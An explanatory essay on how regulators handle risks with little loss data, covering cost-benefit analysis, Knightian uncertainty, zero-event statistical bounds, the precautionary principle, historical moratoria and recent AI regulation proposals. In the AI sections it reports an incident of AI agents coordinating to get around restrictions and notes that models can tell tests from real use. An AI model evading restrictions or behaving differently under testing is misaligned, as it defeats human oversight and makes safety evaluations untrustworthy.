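# How regulators respond to emerging risks with little historical data

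## Why regulators need a record of losses, and what its absence changes

Governments use risk regulation to limit activities that can kill or injure people, destroy property or damage the environment. It covers cars, medicines, aircraft, chemicals, power stations, banks and insurers. Regulators rely heavily on loss data, which are records of how often a kind of harm has happened and how much it cost. An emerging risk has a short or missing loss record, usually because the technology is new and sometimes because the accident people fear is so rare that it has not happened yet. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops posed this problem in their early years, as advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does now. Regulators must still decide whether to restrict such technologies or leave them alone.

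### How a rule comes out of a record

The ordinary method is easiest to see with a familiar hazard, such as a car that skids off the road and rolls over. Electronic stability control senses the skid and automatically brakes individual wheels to keep the car pointing where the driver steers. In 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, made the system compulsory on new light vehicles. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) contains the calculations behind the decision.

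NHTSA started with national crash records, which showed about 34,680 fatal crashes a year involving passenger vehicles, with some 36,110 deaths. A little over half of those crashes involved only one vehicle, and rollovers in such crashes killed 8,769 people. The agency then had to estimate how many of these crashes stability control would prevent. It had experience to draw on here too, because 29 percent of 2006 models already had the system. It estimated that stability control would cut single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for passenger cars and 59 percent for sport utility vehicles.

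Regulators then multiply frequency by average severity to get the expected yearly loss, and multiply that loss by the share a rule would prevent to get the rule's benefit. Manufacturers already planned to fit the system to 71 percent of their 2011 models, so the agency credited the rule only with the lives saved by fitting it to the rest, between 1,547 and 2,534 a year. It valued each prevented death at $3.75 million, added the benefits from preventing injuries and property damage, and subtracted a yearly cost of $985 million, or about $58 per vehicle. The net benefit was between $5.6 billion and $11.4 billion.

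At this stage, an agency can write a technical standard (fit this device) or a performance target (pass this test). NHTSA did both. It required the device because it thought it almost impossible to devise a single test that manufacturers could pass only by fitting it, and it required the test so that nobody could fit a weak version.

Years later, regulators can use the same kind of record to check whether a safety technology worked. Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, compared crashes from 2013 to 2015 among 136 models that had gone from no stability control to having it as standard, with no other safety change at the same time. Vehicles with the system had a 47.7 percent lower risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover, after adjustment for vehicle type and speed. Webb notes that this evaluates the technology and not the federal standard, and many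 manufacturers would have fitted the system anyway. NHTSA estimates that stability control saved more than 7,000 lives between 2011 and 2015.

Financial regulators depend on records in much the same way. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, a company must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 percent of years. Wang (2024) points out in *How AI Challenges Prudential Regulation* that an insurer cannot calculate this amount if it does not know the probability distribution of claims on a major product. Banks can do the equivalent calculation for loan defaults because they make many loans. But for a destructive earthquake in Tokyo, both the chance in a given year and the size of the loss are extremely uncertain. A very large harm with a low or unknown probability, such as this earthquake, is called a tail risk.

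Without a record of losses, analysts can't estimate the frequency of an accident, which is the first entry in the calculation. They may still be able to imagine how bad the accident would be, but they have no frequency to multiply the severity by. They also can't make the comparison NHTSA used to measure how well the device worked, since there are no crashes to compare. And if no accident happened before the rule and none happens after it, nobody can tell whether the rule had any effect.

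Regulators can estimate what a rule would cost without a record of losses. NHTSA, for example, could have priced brakes and sensors without data on a single crash. But an agency that must justify its rules by weighing benefits against costs would then have figures only for the costs, which favours inaction regardless of how dangerous the technology is.

Evidence of harm from AI is uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a research synthesis produced by over 100 experts, with nominees from more than 30 countries. It reports robust evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For risks that may come with future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Even for well-documented harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, systematic data on how common and severe they are are still limited. Engineers in mature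 safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but nobody can yet give a robust figure for the chance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished this predicament, which he called "uncertainty", from "risk". With risk, we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. With uncertainty, we don't, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group.

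Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* uses bursting champagne bottles as an example of risk. A producer loses a nearly constant share of its bottles and treats the loss as one more cost, like labour. Similarly, no one can say whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer covering thousands of buildings can predict the yearly total fairly well. Knight noted that a mathematician can calculate the odds of a die without throwing it, whereas the odds of a house fire have to be worked out from records of past fires. He thought business hazards could almost never be calculated like the odds of a die. Records of past cases make many of them fairly predictable, but an equally important group can't be predicted that way either.

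Keynes (1937) argued in *The General Theory of Employment* that roulette is not uncertain at all and life expectancy is only slightly uncertain. He considered the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention fully uncertain, because there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability. "We simply do not know," Keynes wrote, adding that practical people still have to act, so they behave as if they had calculated the probabilities.

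Later writers on regulation have divided Knight's category into uncertainty and ignorance. Knightian uncertainty now usually means that we can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. For example, we can ask whether AI will cause a disaster on the scale of a world war within fifty years, but we have no past frequency from which to estimate the probability. Ignorance means that we cannot even list the outcomes. The chemists who developed chlorofluorocarbons as a refrigerant around 1930 were concerned about fire and poisoning, and their product posed little risk of either. Nobody considered damage to the ozone layer until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed the mechanism in 1974.

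Real cases often fall in between. An analyst may be confident that the chance of a disaster is between 1 and 10 percent but unable to narrow it further. That range can be enough to justify a rule if the rule would be worth its cost even at 1 percent, which is the idea behind break-even analysis. When there is no usable range, some theorists turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

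Some economists reject the distinction. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. Knight had already partly conceded this, because he accepted that a person facing a single case turns an opinion into odds and acts on them as on any other odds. But a probability inferred from a choice need not rest on any evidence. If someone accepts a bet on an urn whose mix of blue and green balls is undisclosed, we learn about their attitude and nothing about the urn. This matters more to an agency than to a gambler, because an agency has to justify its rules to the people who will pay for them, and the odds its staff would accept are a much weaker justification than a record of 8,769 deaths.

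### What a clean record proves

Defenders of a new technology often point out that nothing terrible has happened so far. This is evidence, and statisticians can say how much.

Suppose that every trial (an operation, a flight, a year of use) carries the same probability *p* of disaster, independently of all the others. The chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were high, a long clean run would be surprising. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* at which the clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening, and to rule out anything higher:

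(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 3 percent. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators have companies apply the same rule to side effects that no trial patient suffered.

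| Trials without an event | Exact 95% upper bound | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. If each year since then counts as one trial, four years without a catastrophe rule out an annual probability above about 53 percent, but the true figure could still be one in three or one in a million. Even 1 in 1,000 would be worrying for an accident that might kill millions, and lowering the bound that far would take about 3,000 comparable system-years without a catastrophe. A system-year is one system in use for one year.

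In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the policy institute RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the US rate at the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries.

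The bound is a ceiling, though, and using it as an estimate is a mistake. Anyone who used 53 percent in a cost-benefit calculation, out of caution, could justify almost any restriction on anything new. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general point that a figure chosen to be conservative can backfire when it is used in further calculations. Statisticians also have no neutral way to turn a clean record into a best guess. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every value of *p* as equally likely, puts the chance of an event next year at 1 in 6 after four years without one. Jeffreys's prior, another standard starting point, gives 1 in 10. The difference comes entirely from the starting assumption. The paper recommends openly including everything one knows about the hazard in that assumption. This is sensible, but the answer will then rest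 mostly on knowledge other than the clean record.

Some safety engineers think the driverless-car calculation is unrealistic for a similar reason. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, objected that nobody develops a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the miles driven should add to the confidence already gained from the design work. The contributor still found the simple calculation useful because it assumes the best possible conditions, in which nothing changes and every mile is relevant, and people continue to claim great safety on evidence that would be inadequate even under those conditions.

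AI is far from those best conditions. A clean record in 2023 is evidence about that year's models, which mostly answered questions. Developers have since released agents that act on computers with limited human oversight, and the weaker systems' record is little evidence about the stronger ones. Counting the earlier years understates the present risk if new capabilities have increased the danger, and overstates it if safeguards have improved faster. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases because it uses one *p* for all years. Knight's difficulty with unusual situations applies here too, because there are plenty of instances but it is doubtful that they form a group.

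Counting each copy of a model as a separate system does not provide 3,000 system-years of independent evidence either. Bengio and colleagues observe that a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and that a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Even separately developed models may share weaknesses. When every copy has the same fault, a million people using one model for a year is closer to a single trial of that fault than to a million. Testing before release could add trials, but models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use, so good behaviour in the test may not carry over.

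### Why waiting for the record has a price

Regulators cannot simply wait for the missing record to accumulate. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, firms, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. This is Collingridge's dilemma, and it is hard to escape because the widespread use that generates the loss data also entrenches the technology.

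Developers already cannot recall an AI model once they have published its weights, the numbers that make it work, and Bengio and colleagues note that repairing a deployed model disrupts the operations of everyone who depends on it. Collingridge proposed keeping technologies flexible and decisions small enough to reverse, so that people could learn from mistakes without large losses.

The pacing problem, a term that the American legal scholar Gary Marchant did much to establish, is that technologies change faster than the laws and agencies that govern them. It differs from Collingridge's dilemma, though writers sometimes treat them as the same. The ability to legislate overnight would not free a parliament from Collingridge's dilemma, because it still would not know what to enact. The pacing problem can arise even when a parliament knows exactly what to enact, if the statute takes five years.

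NHTSA had been working on rollovers since the early 1990s. It added a rollover rating for car buyers in 2001, proposed requiring stability control in 2006 and gave most manufacturers until September 2011 to comply fully. An earlier rule might have saved some of the people who died in the meantime, but the rule was still useful when it took effect because cars skidded in much the same way in 2011 as in 1991. The best AI systems, by contrast, improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some governments have used the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide which developers face stricter duties. Developers have since learned to improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

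Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. The dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is weakest. An "evaluation gap" makes it worse, because a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world.

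Some of the missing evidence already exists, however. AI developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they disclose only part of this. A regulator could obtain some of the rest now, without waiting for an accident. Where the evidence doesn't exist yet, much depends on whether a bad rule or the harm from having no rule would be easier to undo. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, although some groups will have come to benefit from it and want to keep it, as happens with technologies too. But legislation can't undo the release of a pathogen. People who disagree about how to regulate AI often disagree first about which kind of mistake is easier to reverse.

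Regulators have six main responses. They can restrict the technology until someone shows that it is safe, estimate the risk by methods that do not need a record of losses, or wait for evidence. They can also write rules designed to collect that evidence, make companies show that they are managing the risk, or leave the risk to the courts and insurers, who would have to put a price on it.

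## The case for restricting a technology before harm is shown

People who want to restrict a technology until someone shows it is safe usually appeal to the precautionary principle, the view that lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. The principle has many versions, and regulators would have to do far more under some than under others.

### Weak, strong and official versions

The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out only one reason for inaction, and a regulator can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the threat looks minor. Few people object to the weak version, since regulators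 almost never have full certainty. Even NHTSA, with decades of crash records, could only give a range for the number of lives that stability control would save.

The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Unlike the weaker version, theirs does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible, or the precautions to be cost-effective. A regulator who followed it would hold a product back until its developer had shown that it was safe. The participants did not specify how much proof would be enough. No number of accident-free trials can bring the upper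 bound on a risk down to zero, so requiring proof of complete safety amounts to a ban.

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union law, set out its policy in a 2000 Communication. Officials must start with a scientific evaluation that identifies the possible harm and describes what scientists do not know. Politicians then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If they restrict the product, the restriction must be proportionate, consistent with how they treat similar products, and open to revision as the science develops. They must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. European law already required companies to demonstrate that drugs, pesticides and food additives were safe before selling them, and the Commission was willing to extend that requirement to other products case by case. In practice this policy is much closer to the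 Rio Declaration than to the Wingspread Statement, but it also requires regulators to give reasons and revisit them.

None of these texts specifies when a threat that nobody can quantify justifies an expensive restriction. To decide this, a regulator needs a rule for choosing between options without probabilities.

### Gardiner's argument from the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered one. Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, defended a version of the principle built on the maximin rule.

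Suppose you must choose between two options and have no idea how likely any of the outcomes are. With option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. With option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you compare only the worst outcomes, being shot and being slapped, so you choose B. Most people would agree, but they might change their minds if they learned that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, or if option A offered a cure for their child's fatal illness instead of $100.

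The example works because it meets three conditions that John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little for gains above the minimum that the safe option guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcome of the alternative. Rawls was discussing how people would choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. He regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances, most convincing when all three conditions are fully met. Gardiner argued that regulators in a situation that meets them should take precautions against the worst case.

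Gardiner added that the threat must be credible. Without this condition, anyone could block any technology by imagining a disaster. The philosopher Neil Manson had pointed out in 2002 that any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. For all anyone knows, he argued, God severely punishes people who, to avoid future harms, form beliefs that the evidence does not support. Gardiner answered that regulators may ignore possibilities this unrealistic.

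Climate change was one of Gardiner's main examples. The climate system is too complex to give reliable probabilities for the size and timing of the damage, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Gardiner thought one could reasonably argue that genetically modified crops met the conditions too, and the political theorist Jon Elster had earlier applied maximin to nuclear power. Both now look like poor examples. This suggests that careful people can easily believe a technology meets the conditions when it doesn't, though it doesn't refute the argument.

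The conditions on probability and credibility are hard to meet together, because a regulator must know enough to call the threat realistic but too little to say how likely it is. An engineer may understand how a new design could fail without knowing how often it would, but someone who knows that much can often give at least a rough range. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges the claim that Gardiner's version of precaution matches our intuitions about the central cases, and instead proposes a handful of practices from navigation that cannot be ranked as weaker or stronger.

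### Sunstein's objections

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has made the most influential objections to maximin. One is that Gardiner's argument risks being trivial, because a society should obviously remove an unknown chance of catastrophe if it gives up almost nothing to do so. People argue about regulation because precautions are expensive. Sunstein doubts that even climate change meets the "little to gain" condition, since applying maximin to it would mean much higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty.

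Dropping the condition makes the argument less trivial but much less plausible. Sunstein imagines a technology that, compared with a ban, might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or cost $10 million a year, where the probability of each outcome is unknown. Maximin favours the ban, because losing nothing is better than losing $10 million. Few people would accept this. A society following maximin could also spend everything it had on eliminating the first one or two of many possible catastrophes, and have nothing left for hazards that were very bad but not catastrophic and had a 90 percent chance of happening.

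Precautions can also have worst cases. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that rejects modified crops may lose a cheap source of food. If both options could end in disaster, the regulator can't call either one safe. The principle's defenders can reply that maximin still applies, provided the regulator compares the credible worst cases on both sides. This is reasonable, but the decision then depends on how bad and how credible each worst case is, and regulators may disagree about both.

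Sunstein rejects the common objection that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk. If nobody knows the probabilities, choosing the safe option does not show that the chooser would accept any loss to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The objection has some force when analysts can bound the probability. If they know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, a regulator who still considers only the worst case ignores useful information. Sunstein thinks most regulatory problems are of this kind and that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare.

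Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called the maximin rule a terrible idea in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but described four situations in which it is attractive. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support the same decision in two of them, where the worst case is either very bad and not improbable, or improbable but bad enough to dominate the calculation. The third is a "fat tail", where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and the fourth is Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein warned that even then a restriction may eliminate "miracles", extraordinary benefits with a low or unknown probability.

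In later work, Sunstein suggested a rough test for when to use maximin, which needs no probabilities. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and choosing safety does not impose extremely large losses. This is close to Gardiner's position. The main difference is that Gardiner requires the regulator to care little about the gains, while Sunstein only requires the regulator to judge that they are modest compared with the difference between the worst cases.

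Some defenders justify the principle differently. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases it on risk-avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes extra weight, instead of ambiguity-aversion, which means disliking unknown probabilities. A regulator could then give the worst case more weight without ignoring other outcomes, and would not have to abandon precaution once someone estimates the probabilities. This approach avoids the absurd $10 million ban, but it does not settle how much extra weight the worst case deserves, and people with different attitudes to risk will answer that differently.

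### Does AI offer little above the safe option?

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson applied maximin to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argued that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, even while its costs and benefits remain uncertain. As evidence that the threat is credible, he cited a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. The share of experts giving such estimates ranged from 38 to 51 percent in a large 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, depending on how the question was worded.

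If regulators trusted the 10 percent figure, they would hardly need maximin, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction would dominate any ordinary cost-benefit calculation. Even if they did not trust it, they could treat the experts' concern as a sign that the threat is realistic, so AI has a fair claim to meet Gardiner's conditions on credibility, probability and the worst case. Tokson says much less about the remaining condition, although he accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the loss of innovation were likely to outweigh the harm prevented.

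Many of the people most worried about AI also expect the most from it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, predicted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He called for slower progress in the same essay. If his prediction is even roughly right, AI is far from meeting the "little to gain" condition.

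The benefits lost would depend on the restriction. A permanent ban on all AI would give up all the benefits Amodei describes. A two-year pause would postpone them, and a ban on only the most powerful future systems would let doctors and scientists keep using the ones they have. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a pause that delayed real cures would put many people in the same position. But extinction would also end all the benefits, and forecasts of miraculous cures have no more of a track record than forecasts of catastrophe.

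AI therefore does not meet Gardiner's condition as written. A short pause could pass Sunstein's looser test, but a permanent ban would be much less likely to. A pause in one country also has its own worst case, in which a more dangerous developer elsewhere builds the technology first.

### Stopping the work: the recombinant DNA moratorium

A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, ideally with a plan for ending it. The standard example began in July 1974, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that did not naturally have them, or that put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. Researchers mostly used *Escherichia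 coli*, which lives in the human gut, and the group feared that an altered strain might escape and spread. They acknowledged that the risk was only potential and that they had few experimental data on it.

Scientists broadly complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. These combined four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to a sealed facility, with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH still prohibited a few classes of experiment. The guidelines bound only researchers funded by NIH, though many companies followed them voluntarily.

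NIH then relaxed the rules as evidence came in. Researchers found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. To test the original fear, government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. Starting in 1979, NIH exempted many experiments from the guidelines, which it loosened again in the early 1980s. By 1982, US regulators had approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria.

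The fears proved largely unfounded, but the moratorium disrupted little research. It covered a narrow set of experiments that relatively few laboratories could do, and most of them resumed within two years. Scientists could also test the feared mechanism safely, so there was a clear way to find out whether to lift the restrictions. A halt is much harder to end when the feared event is rare, or when nobody can safely create it in a laboratory.

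### Proof before sale: drug approval after thalidomide

Pre-market approval puts the burden of proof on the developer permanently. From 1938, American drug companies had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. In September 1960 the company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's medical reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period. By late 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide but relatively few in the United States, where Merrell had distributed it only for trials.

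Congress responded in 1962 by ending automatic approval of new drugs. A drug now stayed off the market until the FDA explicitly approved it, and the company had to show through controlled studies that it was effective as well as safe. The older safety rule had already kept thalidomide off the American market, with the help of an unusually stubborn reviewer.

Requiring approval before sale makes the developer gather the missing data on harm by testing the drug on volunteers before the public uses it. These trials can miss rare side effects. One that appears in none of 3,000 patients could still harm about 1,000 in a million users. Approval also makes patients wait longer for drugs that turn out to be good. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after a 1962 law tightened approval, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall the law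 caused.

The drug approval method transfers only partly to AI. A regulator could require tests for known faults before release, much as it does for drugs. But a developer can't test the risk of a global catastrophe on a small scale, the way a drug trial gives small doses to a few volunteers. Until researchers can show convincingly that a very capable system is safe, a strict approval rule would amount to a moratorium with no clear end.

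### Restricting advanced AI

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that combines both tools with a permanent ban. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying such a system, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

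After the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the agency before starting work and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction.

Besides speculating about the future, the sponsors cited an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI gained internet access and coordinated to get around restrictions (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026). They said the company took nearly two weeks to discover this. They also noted that several developers had promised to halt if their technology outran their safeguards. Such incidents make the threat more credible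 in Gardiner's sense. They are weaker evidence about how likely an eventual catastrophe is, and they don't show that a permanent ban is better than a pause.

The bill's broad definitions are a serious weakness. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits they want to ban. If so, the bill would take away benefits people already have, making it even harder to argue that there is little to lose. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but the bill's wording would have to allow for them.

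Some people who want strict regulation oppose the permanent ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long called for a federal AI agency, accepted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, but thought a permanent and unilateral ban went too far. The sponsors respond to the objection about unilateral action by saying that the United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Whether other countries would agree is uncertain. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

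Companies can also hold back voluntarily, as Berg's group did. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

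The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of Anthropic delaying one training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in this model the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The estimate doesn't cover whether the company uses the time to make its weights harder to steal, which was one of the main reasons for the delay.

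Amodei has also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated that the longer wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's. The delay is modest in their analysis because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

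Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much delay safety requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He argued that careful choices could make the risks very small. Lifland expects that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

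## The case for estimating the risk without a record

How long a regulator should delay depends partly on how large the danger is. Many economists and lawyers think a regulator without a record of losses should estimate the risk anyway and publish the estimate. They argue that regulators rely on an implicit estimate even when they decline to give a number. An agency that imposes a billion-dollar rule has in effect judged the benefits to be worth at least a billion dollars, and if it rejects the rule, it has judged them to be worth less. Publishing the estimate lets other people check that judgement.

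This slightly overstates the case. A decision reveals only whether the agency thinks the benefits exceed the costs, and it may not reveal even that if a statute required the rule. But an agency that is free to choose needs some opinion about the size of the risk, and critics can't easily challenge that opinion if the agency hasn't stated it.

### Priced costs and unpriced benefits

Since 1993, an executive order has required US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees these assessments and explains the method in Circular A-4, a guidance document it issued in 2003 and revised in November 2023. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) required OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4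 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, confirms the return to the 2003 version, which he considers useful but in need of improvement.

The two versions differ on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down future costs and benefits. According to Cordes, the 2003 version uses 7 percent by default but sometimes allows lower rates such as 3 percent, while the 2023 draft proposed 1.7 percent. The difference matters for dangers that may be decades away. A $1 trillion catastrophe thirty years from now counts as about $131 billion today at 7 percent, $412 billion at 3 percent and $603 billion at 1.7 percent.

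Circular A-4 tells agencies to put a dollar value on effects whenever they reasonably can, but it lets them describe the rest in words. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) reports on 30 major rules that OMB reviewed in fiscal year 2023, excluding those that mainly redistributed federal money. For 11 of them (36.7 percent), agencies "did not quantify either costs or benefits", which could mean that both figures were missing or that only one was.

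*Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) examined all 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013. Agencies fully quantified both costs and benefits for only two of them. In 36 cases they gave figures for the costs but none for the benefits, and in nine cases they did the reverse. One reason for the imbalance is that the companies that would bear the costs have an incentive to supply the figures.

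A missing figure can damage a rule in court. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency over limits on mercury from power plants. The agency had estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the benefit of reducing mercury at only about $5 million a year. The $5 million covered harm to children whose mothers ate contaminated fish while pregnant. The agency described other harms at length, including damage to the heart and immune system, but gave them no dollar value. It also expected at least $37 billion in total benefits, mostly from cutting fine particles, but opponents argued that the mercury figure was the relevant one. The Court objected on the legal ground that the agency had ignored costs when it first decided to regulate. Masur and Posner think the 1,920-to-1 ratio of costs to mercury benefits also had a significant influence on the ruling.

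### Publishing a guess and revising it

Masur and Posner would let agencies guess, provided they publish the guess and check it later. They imagine a factory that starts using a chemical called substance X. Substance X causes cancer in rats that eat very large amounts of it, a few people exposed to it have developed cancer, and some of the factory's workers complain of headaches. Nobody has systematically studied its effects on people. A safety official wants to require masks, which would cost $1 million, but an economist objects that the benefits are zero.

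The official has worked on such chemicals for decades, though, and can give figures when pressed. About 100 workers will come into contact with substance X, and each has a 1 percent chance of dying of cancer as a result. Half of them will get ten headaches a year, and would pay $20 to avoid each one. At $6 million per death, the benefit of the masks is

100 × 0.01 × $6,000,000 + 50 × 10 × $20 = $6,010,000.

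Nearly all of this comes from the 1 percent, which is a guess. But the masks would be worth their cost at any cancer risk above about 0.165 percent, so the official could have overestimated the risk sixfold and still be right to require them.

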